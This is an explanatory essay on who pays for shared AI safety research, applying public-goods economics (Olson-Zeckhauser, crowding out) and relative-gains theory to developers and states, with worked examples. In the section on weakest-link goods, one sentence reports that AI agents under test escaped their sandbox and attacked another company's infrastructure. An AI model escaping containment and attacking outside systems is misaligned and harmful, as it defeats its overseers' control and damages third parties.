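# Who pays for shared AI safety work: cost-sharing and free-riding among states and developers

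## What shared AI safety work is and why paying for it is a problem

Suppose a research institute asks five rival AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to pay into a fund for alignment research. This research looks for ways to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. The fund will publish everything it finds, so a developer that pays nothing can read the results as soon as the developers that paid.

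A common safety programme is safety work that several actors pay for and that benefits more than one of them. It can be a research fund (such as the Alignment Project, led by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute), a body that tests models, or a shared system for reporting accidents. Both governments and companies can pay for it. Each payer bears the full cost of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit it produces.

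Economists call something a public good if one actor's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A published method for detecting deception in a model is a public good, because a hundred developers can apply it at once and its funders cannot stop anyone from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as standard international examples. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude others. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged exchanges of information among its members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI does not belong to it, nor do any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

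Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it, like the developer that uses the fund's papers without contributing. A company can do this without bad faith, because it can believe the research is well worth the price but expect the other four to pay for it anyway.

Rivalry adds a separate difficulty. Say that the fund costs each developer $5 million, and that its results are worth $10 million to one developer and $30 million to a competitor with more products to apply them to. The first developer's absolute gain, what it gets whatever others get, is $5 million. Its relative gain, what it gets compared with its rival, is minus $20 million. A developer that looks only at the first number joins, and one that cares enough about the second refuses a programme that would have left it better off. (How much states care about the second number is an old dispute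 among scholars of international relations.)

### How contributions add up

Whom to invite into shared safety work depends on how the contributions combine. In an invented example, three developers put in 10, 4 and 1 units of effort. If safety depends on the sum, they get 15. If it depends on the best single effort, they get 10, and the two smaller contributions add nothing. If it depends on the weakest effort, they get 1. If the smallest contributor then adds one more unit, the sum rises to 16, the best effort stays at 10, and the weakest effort doubles to 2.

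In his book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett uses distinctions of this kind to sort global public goods into five classes. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), written for the research group AI Impacts, applies his classification to AI. Besides the three classes just described, Barrett includes mutual restraint, where countries provide the good by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they provide it by all doing the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for oil tankers. In the table below, the columns on money and enforcement are Barrett's, as Wulfsohn reproduces them. The AI examples and the column on invitations apply the scheme to common safety programmes.

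| How it adds up | AI example | Whom to invite | Does anyone need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation ("aggregate effort") | Money for research | Anyone with money, the largest payers first | Yes, with richer countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
| Best shot ("single best effort") | One alignment method that works for all | The few able to find it, and whoever will fund them | Yes, if several actors provide the good together | Not normally |
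| Weakest link | Basic precautions at every developer | Everyone who could cause serious harm, willing or not | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Mutual restraint | Not releasing a dangerous kind of model | Everyone able to build one | No | Yes |
| Coordination | One format for incident reports | Enough actors to make the format standard | No | No, but participation has to pass a threshold |

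Wulfsohn classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system and giving it the right values as single best effort. Barrett's example of that class is defence against asteroids, which at least one country is likely to find worth paying for alone. Wulfsohn inferred that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at the technical problem if they were not racing each other. He worried more that a country might capture the benefits of such a system for itself. He classed protection against that as mutual restraint, which nobody has to pay for but which is hard to enforce. He placed no AI task under aggregate effort or weakest link.

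That last omission looks like a mistake now, though an understandable one. Wulfsohn assumed that governments would be leading the work, and said that this differed from the situation of his day. Companies still lead it, and a company captures a smaller share of the world's benefit from safe AI than a large country does, so there is less reason to expect that one of them will pay for the work alone. Several developers are also near the frontier, and each can do damage outside its own company. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI is well funded and well known, so an organiser who looks for the weakest link only among small firms may miss it.

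Blomquist and colleagues place basic safety capability and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, in the weakest-link class. They place breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) under best shot, and the joint development of assessment standards under aggregate effort. Placing standards there is debatable, because Barrett classifies common standards under coordination, where there is no cost to share.

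One programme can fall into several classes. Contributions to the alignment fund add up, so the funding is a summation good. The fund may aim to produce a single good method, which is a best-shot good. That method protects people only if the careless developer adopts it too, so adoption is a weakest-link good. An organiser can therefore collect money from a few rich payers and still fail, because the developer that most needed the result never joined, never read it, or found it too expensive to apply. In that case, it may make sense to invite the weakest member without asking it for money.

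### Whether AI safety is a public good

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions in several countries including China, present the case for calling AI safety a global public good and much of the case against it. In favor, they argue that safety work also protects people outside the country and company that did it. Knowledge spreads too, because the field is used to open preprints and open-source code. A developer can hold back a new technique for a while, but it ends up influencing others. The developer still pays the full cost of its precautions, so markets may supply too few of them. They think calling AI safety a global public good could help justify public money and international coordination.

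*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by applying the usual argument for public research grants: exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others, so there is probably too little of it. This conclusion is rightly tentative, because nobody knows how much of the remaining work is exploratory and how much is routine improvement. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar argument about precaution. Whoever slows development or keeps emergency capacity on standby pays for it, while the benefit is spread thinly over many, so parties predictably free-ride and hold out.

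Firms do have a commercial reason to pay for some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so they buy safety for their own profit, and competition generally pushes them to buy more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may buy too little, because its training benefits every firm and the fees do not fully repay it. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and a firm has much less reason to spend on preventing accidents whose victims are not customers.

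Blomquist and colleagues' most serious reservation concerns what they call the safety-capability paradox. Some safety measures also make a system more capable, and some can't be carried out without advanced capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post on unpublished safety work, treats it as a grey area for that reason. If a common fund had paid for RLHF, it would also have improved every rival's product.

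Blomquist and colleagues try to distinguish separable from entangled safety work. They class tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms as separable. They class technical alignment research, which the imagined fund would pay for, as entangled, along with reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly). The boundary is unclear for some work. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, depending on how much AI reasoning they need, and they use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as an example of entangled work in one part of the paper and separable work in another.

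Safety work that adds no capability can still be hard to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed four areas for four risks: advancing AI capabilities in general, advancing a rival's in particular, exposing secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They judged verification (confirming a claim about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than common infrastructure and evaluations. Tests for chemical or biological weapons capability can reveal sensitive national security information even if they don't improve any model. Separating safety from capability, as Blomquist and colleagues want to do, would therefore address only some of a suspicious partner's concerns.

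Their next reservation is that developers can withhold results through patents, trade secrets or simply not publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may do this to be seen as the only safe company, to gain a head start if regulation tightens, or to avoid embarrassment over a fix that works but costs too much to use. The evidence is limited and varies by company. The post cites a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and a *Financial Times* report of a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers described themselves as generally free to publish. The post's author calls parts of it speculative and thinks lack of time explains most of the unpublished work. The driverless car industry offers a clearer precedent, as company staff told interviewers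 they regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry about the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few developers and states that create most of the risk may more easily avoid their own. Companies may also spend less on research if they expect to have to give away what they discover.

The term "public good" fits a lower chance of disaster better than it fits the things people pay for. Computing power and skilled researchers are ordinary scarce resources. A finding is a public good if its owner publishes it and a club good if its owner restricts it to paying members, so the status of a fund's results depends partly on the fund's terms. Restricting results to members gives outsiders a reason to pay, but a careless developer that doesn't join will lack the method that would have made it less dangerous.

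### States and developers as payers

Governments use taxes to deal with free-riding on defence or roads at home. They have no equivalent remedy between countries because, as Wulfsohn notes, no world government can impose a charge on states and enforce it. A state can therefore fund a common programme more easily than most actors can, but it still has a strong incentive to let other states pay first.

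A developer pays for shared safety work out of its revenue or its investors' money, and its directors answer to shareholders. The law firm Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties among the legal risks for companies that agree to slow down together. Contributing to research costs far less than slowing down, but a shareholder can still ask what the company gets from contributing that it would not have got for free.

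Competition law also constrains companies, though lawyers disagree about how much. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls fear of antitrust law a central factor deterring American developers from working together on risks. The two federal enforcement agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration among competitors in late 2024, and company lawyers now hesitate to let researchers call their counterparts at other companies. The paper was written by people who helped develop a legislative remedy, so it is not neutral. Current and former officials mostly doubt that companies need an exemption, according to statements in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane,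 said that his company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Much of this disagreement concerns different kinds of cooperation. A joint decision to delay a model can look like competitors restricting output, which antitrust law treats severely. Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk, and paying for published research probably does too, although Holland & Knight warn that the American statute on joint research gives only partial protection. The law most restricts what Barrett calls mutual restraint, which involves no expense to share. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect both information-sharing and coordinated delays against listed dangers if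 companies act in good faith and notify the Department of Justice before a delay. Its sponsors have reportedly had it added to a defence act, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* describes the chances of progress before the end of 2026 as slim.

Developers and states also compete for different things. A developer fears losing customers and its place at the frontier. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A state fears for its security, and one that leads in AI may refuse a safety project that would let a rival catch up. Yet leading states sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent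 unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

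## How much each actor pays when it counts only its own benefit

Rivalry complicates the decision to pay, so suppose at first that each actor considers only what a common safety programme is worth to itself and what its own payment costs. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) modelled this situation in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They mainly had NATO in mind but meant their model to fit any organisation that independent countries set up to pursue common interests, and its logic doesn't require the members to be countries.

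### The Olson and Zeckhauser model

A country deciding how much to spend on defence compares the value of one more unit of defence (the marginal benefit) with the cost of that unit. Later units are worth less than early ones, so the country keeps buying until the marginal benefit falls to the cost.

If the country joins an alliance, its allies' forces protect it too. This free protection has the same effect as a rise in income. The country will usually want somewhat more defence in total than it had alone, but it will also want more of everything else, so it cuts its own defence spending. Olson and Zeckhauser drew a curve showing how much a country would spend at every level of spending by its allies. Each ally has such a curve. Where the curves cross, every member is paying the amount it prefers given what the others pay, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Sometimes the curves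 don't cross, because one member wants far more than the others. That member then pays for everything, and the alliance gets what that member would have bought alone.

The alliance will therefore provide too little by its members' own standards. A paying member stops when its own benefit from another unit equals that unit's cost. But every member benefits from each unit, so the group would do best to continue until the members' combined benefit from another unit equals its cost. The combined benefit is larger than any one member's share, so the members stop too early. Olson and Zeckhauser found no exception to this as long as the members still place some value on having more.

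The model also implies the exploitation hypothesis, the claim that the largest members pay more than their proportional share. The "largest" members here are those that place the highest absolute value on the shared good. This is usually because they have big economies, but a country on the enemy's border can also count as large.

The argument uses two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Their people have the same incomes and tastes, but Big Atlantis has twice as many of them. If Big Atlantis pays twice as much for defence, the burden per person is equal. Both countries enjoy the same total amount of defence, and an extra unit costs each of them the same. But that unit protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so Big Atlantis would be willing to pay twice as much for it. As a result, either Big Atlantis wants to add to its forces or Little Atlantis wants to cut its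 own, and the burdens become unequal.

Olson and Zeckhauser found the predicted pattern in NATO's spending figures for 1964 but drew no moral conclusion from it. Small members pay little and large members pay a lot because doing so serves their own interests. Olson and Zeckhauser thought American lectures about fair shares would be ineffective and divisive.

They allowed one exception to the exploitation hypothesis. In an all-out war, a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut its own spending when its allies spend more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. Similarly, if a safety fund were set up just after a serious AI accident, developers might for a while pay in regardless of what the others contributed.

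The model also assumes that each unit costs the same no matter how many a member buys. In practice, a small country can raise its first few battalions cheaply, which keeps its spending above the very low level in the model. A small developer can spare two researchers more easily than fifty.

### An illustration with three developers

This example uses made-up numbers. A large, a middle and a small developer can pay into a programme of size G, where each unit costs $1 million. In millions of dollars, the programme is worth 6 ln G to the large developer, 3 ln G to the middle one and 1 ln G to the small one. The natural logarithm, ln, is a convenient formula for a value that grows more slowly as the programme gets larger. It equals zero at G = 1, and a smaller programme is worth nothing to anyone.

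The large developer gets a benefit of 6/G from one more unit. That equals the cost when G is 6, so it would buy 6 units if it were alone. The middle developer gets 3/G, so it would buy 3. The small developer gets 1/G, which never exceeds the cost, so it would buy nothing.

Suppose the large and middle developers each pay what they would have paid alone. G is then 9, and the last unit is worth only 0.67 to the large developer and 0.33 to the middle one, so both have overspent. The large developer is willing to raise G to 6 and the middle developer only to 3, so once the large developer has paid for 6, the others have no reason to add anything.

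| Developer | Value of the programme | Pays when each decides alone | Payoff then (G = 6) | Payoff if the three paid 6, 3 and 1 (G = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 ln G | 6 | 4.75 | 7.82 |
| Middle | 3 ln G | 0 | 5.38 | 3.91 |
| Small | 1 ln G | 0 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| Total | 10 ln G | 6 | 11.92 | 13.03 |

The large developer gets 60% of the benefit and pays all of the cost. The middle developer values the programme half as much but has a larger net gain, 5.38 against 4.75, because it pays nothing. The large developer still gains substantially, so it has no reason to withdraw if it counts only its own benefit.

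The three marginal benefits sum to 10/G, so the group does best when G is 10. Its total payoff would then be 13.03, which is 1.11 more than the three get by deciding separately. But if they split the cost in proportion to value, as in the last column, the middle and small developers would do worse than by free-riding, so any agreement would have to give them smaller shares of the cost.

Even a size of 10 is best only for the three payers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If everyone outside the three companies together valued the programme at 20 ln G, the best size for everyone combined would be 30. Developers could therefore agree that a fund has all the money it needs when it is still much too small for the rest of the world.

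The free-riding in this example is extreme because a developer's budget has no effect on how much safety work it wants. Olson and Zeckhauser got the same all-or-nothing result for their two countries when they left out the effects of income, and a less lopsided result when they included them.

The example assumes that all three developers decide at once. If the large developer could first credibly and permanently commit to paying nothing, the middle developer would buy 3 units by itself. The large developer would then get 6 ln 3, about 6.59, instead of 4.75, and the programme would be half the size. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* showed more generally that less of a good may be supplied if the actor who values it most contributes first. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), found the smaller total in one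 version of a laboratory test, although contributions were less extreme than predicted and first movers did not gain the predicted advantage.

Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could succeed by threatening to withhold its contribution. If the United States disarmed to make Europe pay, it might lose its independence before Europe responded. A large member also loses more by withholding its contribution, and can gain only a small addition from a small ally. The threat is more believable for a research fund, because a developer that skips a year of payments can resume them.

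Large countries also lose bargaining power when they sign alliance treaties, which don't usually settle who pays what. Once a large country has signed, it can no longer threaten to leave a small ally undefended for failing to pay. Similarly, a fund that promises at the outset to publish everything can't threaten to withhold its work from developers that haven't paid.

### When a government adds money

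If a government puts $2 million into the three developers' programme, the large developer still wants a total of $6 million, so it cuts its own payment from $6 million to $4 million. The programme is no bigger than before, and the government has in effect given $2 million to the large developer. Economists call this crowding out. The large developer keeps cutting its payment by whatever the government adds, until the government has put in $6 million. If the government puts in $7 million, the large developer pays nothing and the programme grows by $1 million.

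Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, credit the economist Peter Warr with discovering that this can happen in a much wider range of cases. Suppose a contributor gives $10 to a cause and then has to pay a $2 tax that goes to the same cause. If she cuts her gift to $8, she and the cause each have as much money as before. She chose that combination before the tax, so she has no reason to change it now.

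Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that, in the general case and under weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium, and a small shift of wealth among contributors leaves total contributions unchanged. A larger shift changes both who contributes and the total. Ley (1996), surveying the same model in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, explains that a shift is small enough as long as no contributor loses more than it was originally contributing.

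Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that in this theory contributors with identical preferences all end up with the same amount to spend on themselves, so a richer contributor pays more than a poorer one by the full difference in income. If two such developers had budgets of $20 billion and $5 billion and both paid into a fund, their payments would differ by $15 billion. That gap is implausible, so the theory's prediction of dollar-for-dollar crowding out is better treated as a benchmark than as a forecast.

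It also depends on several conditions:

- **The tax falls on contributors, and on none of them by more than it was giving.** An actor that gave nothing has no gift to cut. Most taxpayers don't donate to AI safety research, so much of a government's money is new to the field. A developer that was already paying may still cut back, but if its wishes depend on its budget, it will usually offset only part of the new money.
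- **Actors know each other's means.** Barbieri and Malueg found that when they don't, crowding out can be less than one-for-one, exactly one-for-one or more.
- **No contributor is big enough to move prices.** *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result fails if contributors take account of their effect on the relative prices of private goods, even when all the countries involved are identical.
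- **The government buys the same thing.** Public money for testing models does not replace a developer's spending on interpretability. With several public goods, as Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, showed, voluntary payment typically produces the wrong mix as well as too little overall.

A government can also subsidise payments instead of making its own. If it refunds half of every payment to the three-developer programme and taxes the three equally to cover the refunds, another $1 million unit costs the large developer $500,000 after the refund, plus about $167,000 in extra tax. The large developer keeps paying until 6/G falls to 0.67, so the programme reaches 9 units instead of 6. Andreoni and Bergstrom proved that a higher subsidy in such a scheme always increases the total, provided that people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer.

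However, the subsidy's effect depends on how the government finances it. Andreoni had earlier studied a scheme with fixed taxes, in which the government pays the subsidies first and spends whatever is left on the public good. Each subsidy payment then reduces the government's own spending on the good, and small subsidies have no effect. Both schemes require the power to tax, which a group of states lacks.

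Sometimes free-riders would gain by giving money to the actor that pays for the public good. Faias and colleagues describe a case, due to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, with three actors of whom only one contributes. Each free-rider gives the contributor $1, and the contributor spends part of the $2 on the public good. If the addition is worth more than $1 to each free-rider, everyone is better off. This is easier to achieve with more free-riders. But each free-rider would prefer that the others pay, so they need an agreement.

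### Private benefits

Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that a payment often buys more than the shared good, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it was pursuing a national aim, but it may also have strengthened NATO. Sandler and other economists later developed this idea as joint products, which are private benefits that a contributor gets along with the shared one. A developer that funds alignment research might get a better reputation, early access to results, or staff who learn from the work.

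Joint products raise payments because they reduce the net cost of contributing. In the three-developer example, if every dollar paid brings the payer 40 cents of private benefit, perhaps because the researchers test their methods on the payer's own models, a $1 million unit has a net cost of $600,000. The large developer keeps paying until the value it gets from the last unit, 6/G in millions of dollars, falls to $600,000, which happens at 10 units. The other two still pay nothing, since the last unit is worth only $300,000 to the middle developer. The lower net cost also raises the best size for the group to about 17 units.

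A different private benefit has a different effect. Suppose that any developer paying at least $1 million gets a seat on the programme's board, and values the seat at $900,000. The middle and small developers now each pay $1 million. The large developer, which still wants a total of 6, cuts its payment to 4. The seats have spread the cost more evenly without buying any more research. In this example, a benefit has to grow with the size of the payment to make the programme bigger. (The large developer would offset less of the new money if its budget affected how much research it wanted.)

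Olson and Zeckhauser thought that private benefits ease both underprovision and disproportionate burdens. They concluded that allies that distrust each other may keep larger forces in case they fall out, and that those forces also serve the alliance. Such an alliance coordinates less well but may still be stronger than one whose members agree on everything. They warned that too much unity in common ventures might prove "extremely expensive" for the United States.

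This applies to AI only in part. A developer that distrusts others may well spend more on safety research, but it can keep the results to itself, whereas an ally's army deters the common enemy even if the allies dislike each other. Some private benefits also reduce the shared one. If paying members get results six months early, everyone else goes without them until then.

Members can also trade contributions for influence. A country may supply extra forces in return for more say over alliance policy, or give way on policy so that others will contribute more. According to Olson and Zeckhauser, this can widen the gap in contributions, because the members that get the policy they want value the alliance more. A large developer that chooses a fund's research agenda may be more willing to pay for it, while smaller members may lose interest in research designed around someone else's models.

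### Group size

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups have particular trouble providing public goods. When a group is very large, each member's share of the benefit is so small that usually nobody has a reason to pay voluntarily. Olson and Zeckhauser gave this as the reason states collect taxes and labour unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, some members may gain enough to make significant sacrifices, although the group will still tend to provide too little of the good. On this view, it is encouraging that only a few developers train the most capable AI models.

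The example partly supports Olson's argument. If the three developers are replaced with ten that each value the programme at 1 ln G, its total value is still 10 ln G and its best size is still 10 units, but no developer gains enough to buy even the first unit, so the programme never starts. A single developer that valued the programme at 10 ln G would buy all 10 units.

The number of developers matters less than this comparison suggests, because the largest single stake determines the amount in this example. If a fourth developer with a value of 1 ln G joins the original three, the large developer still pays for 6 units. The programme does not shrink, but the best size rises to 11 units, so the shortfall grows. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that a union of NATO's smaller members might contribute more than they did separately. Here, if the middle and small developers merged, the new company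 would have a value of 4 ln G and would still pay nothing.

Faias and colleagues describe the early work on how the number of potential contributors affects efficiency as inconclusive. They also cite a 1988 result by Andreoni that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest contributes. If this result applies, an organiser who asks fifty AI companies to pay should expect most of the money to come from very few of them.

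Developers can be required to pay for shared safety work instead of being left to pay voluntarily, and the requirement need not be a tax. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a rule requiring AI developers to join an insurance scheme. If the insurer were a mutual, owned by the developers it covers, the rule would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

Members of a small group are also more likely than those of a large one to react to each other's payments. Olson and Zeckhauser's model leaves this out by assuming that each member ignores how the others might react. They defended this assumption for NATO but accepted that such reactions can be profoundly important in an industry with few firms. A large firm may start a price war to drive out a smaller competitor, while an alliance usually wants more members. AI developers with a common safety fund have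 both motives, since each would like more companies to pay into the fund but fewer to compete with it for customers.

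## What changes when actors also care about being ahead

In the three-developer example, each company compared only its own benefit with its own payment. Real rivals may also care how much the others gain. The most developed theory of this is about states, and it was first used to explain why countries reject deals that would make them better off.

### Why a state might refuse a gain

Kenneth Waltz made the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains states' behaviour mainly by anarchy, the lack of any authority above them. Under anarchy, nobody has to rescue a state, so each looks after its own survival. Waltz argued that when two insecure states could both profit from a deal, each has to ask which of them will profit more. If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share may later use it to harm or destroy the other,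 even if its intentions are good now, because intentions can change.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this argument against the more hopeful neoliberal institutionalists, including Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod. They accepted that states live under anarchy but thought the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating. They often illustrated the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Players who meet repeatedly can escape the dilemma if each cooperates only as long as the other does. On this view, international institutions help by making cheating easier to spot.

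Grieco objected that these models assume states care only about their own payoffs, an assumption realists had never accepted. He noted that Arthur Stein, one of the scholars he was criticising, had himself called it a liberal assumption. In the realist view, a state fears both that its partner may cheat and that an honest partner may still gain more. Inspections help only with the first fear. For example, auditors could confirm that five developers had each paid into a research fund, but the developer with the fewest products would still see its largest competitor profit most.

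Grieco expressed the second fear as a formula. A state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. He held that k is always above zero, but that it is higher between old adversaries than between old allies, and higher on security than on economic matters. It also rises if the state is in decline, or if the partner can easily turn its gains into power or into influence on other issues. Grieco thought rivals could still agree if the gains roughly preserved the existing balance between them, and that they might make concessions to each other to preserve it.

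### A weight on rivals' gains

A slightly different formula is easier to use with several actors. As an illustration, suppose that each actor values an outcome like this:

value = own payoff − r × (average payoff of the others)

The relative-gains weight, r, is 0 for an actor that ignores its rivals and 1 for an actor that cares only about the difference between itself and them. With two actors, r is a rescaling of the sensitivity, k, in Grieco's formula, and equals k/(1 + k). A k of 1 gives an r of 0.5, and a k of 9 gives 0.9. Because r stays below 1 for any finite k, even a very sensitive state in Grieco's formula places some value on a gain that both sides share equally.

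In the three-developer example, where the programme was worth 6 ln G, 3 ln G and 1 ln G, the large developer's two rivals get an average benefit of 2 ln G. The large developer now values the programme at (6 − 2r) ln G before costs, so it pays for 6 − 2r units, which is 6 if r is 0, 5 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 1. The other two still pay nothing. The table gives the value each developer places on the result, in millions of dollars. Zero means the developer would be just as happy with no programme.

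| Developer | r = 0 (G = 6) | r = 0.5 (G = 5) | r = 1 (G = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.75 | 3.05 | 1.55 |
| Middle | 5.38 | 3.26 | 1.31 |
| Small | 1.79 | −0.76 | −2.85 |
| Total (before rounding) | 11.92 | 5.55 | 0 |

Rivalry changes the small developer's position most. At r = 0.5, it would rather the programme didn't exist, even though it pays nothing and counts the large developer's $5 million bill as a benefit. This preference begins once r passes about 0.34. Such a developer might go beyond free-riding and lobby against the programme, or refuse to give researchers access to its models.

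The large developer keeps paying because it benefits more than its rivals from each unit of safety work. If all three benefited equally, it would have much less reason to pay. An organiser worried about rivalry may therefore find the large developer easier to keep than the minor members, who looked like harmless free-riders when r was 0.

### Two rivals and many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined how much it would matter if states sought relative gains. He found that seeking relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors and gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the situation would not be a prisoner's dilemma for actors that counted only their own gains.

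Suppose two developers each decide every year whether to pay $1 million for research, and each payment is worth $800,000 to each of them. A developer that pays alone loses $200,000, while each gains $600,000 if both pay. This is a prisoner's dilemma even at r = 0, when neither cares about being ahead. If each threatens to stop for good once the other stops, they can keep paying as long as each values a dollar next year at 25 cents or more today. At r = 0.5 they need to value it at 67 cents or more, because shared gains count for less and getting ahead counts for more. At r = 1 the threat can't keep them both paying, however patient they are.

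Now suppose each payment is worth $1.5 million to both developers. At r = 0 there is no dilemma, because each developer gains by paying whether or not its rival pays. The same is true for any r below one third. Above that, each would prefer not to pay and the prisoner's dilemma appears, although repeated dealings can still sustain payment if r is not too high.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter even less with more than two competitors. If two states out of many make a deal, each can lose ground only to its partner, while both gain ground on everyone else. This is encouraging for shared safety programmes, since there are several leading developers and many states, but it doesn't apply to all such programmes.

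To see why, suppose that n developers are all rivals and that a programme is worth b ln G to each developer that benefits from it. If everyone benefits, the average rival gets as much as the payer does. The payer then values the programme at (1 − r)b ln G and would buy (1 − r)b units by itself. The number of rivals has dropped out of the formula. With b = 6 and r = 0.5, it buys 3 units whether it has one rival or a hundred. (If the formula gives less than about 2.7, the developer buys nothing, because so small a programme isn't worth its cost.)

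If only m of the n developers benefit, including the payer, the average rival gets (m − 1)/(n − 1) of the payer's benefit. The payer would then buy b(1 − r(m − 1)/(n − 1)) units. With the same b and r, a developer whose results reach one of its ten rivals would buy 5.7 units, nearly as many as it would without rivalry.

Snidal's reassurance therefore applies better to a club than to a fund that publishes everything. One club member may fall behind another, but both pull ahead of outsiders. Publishing gives contributors no such lead, because outsiders can use the results too. The developer that cares most about its rank has the most reason to ask for restricted results, even though restricting them leaves careless outsiders without the method.

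In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

The formula above assumes that an actor cares equally about all its rivals, which a realist could reject. The United States presumably worries more about China's progress in AI than about Portugal's. If a payer puts nearly all the weight on one rival, it buys about (1 − r)b units when that rival benefits and about b units when it doesn't, and adding a hundred other beneficiaries barely changes either amount. Snidal allowed for something like this when he wrote that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation if a few states are central. That qualification may matter more for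 AI than his general result.

### How a rival's gain becomes a loss

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states can behave as neorealists predict without the taste for being ahead that r has so far seemed to represent. They can care only about what they themselves end up with and still behave this way if their circumstances make a partner's gain dangerous. Economists already reason this way about firms. A monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit but behave differently because they face different constraints. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on the dispute, takes this comparison from Powell.

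The constraint that mattered in Powell's model was the cost of using force. Take two states, A and B, that each hold territory worth 50. A deal would give A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 3, and B's larger gain would raise its chance of winning a war for all the territory from 50% to 60%. If war costs each side 15, attacking would leave B with an expected 45, less than the 50 it already holds. It stays at peace, and A can safely take the deal. If war costs only 5, attacking brings B an expected 55. A would then have to hand over territory worth at least 5 to keep the peace, so it refuses a deal that offered it 1. (These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not Powell's.)

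A wants the same thing in both cases. An observer who saw A refuse the second deal might infer a high r, but that r would only be shorthand for a loss A expected later. If war became more expensive, the apparent r would fall. Powell's account is therefore more useful than a fixed weight to someone designing a programme, because it directs attention to what a rival could do with its gains.

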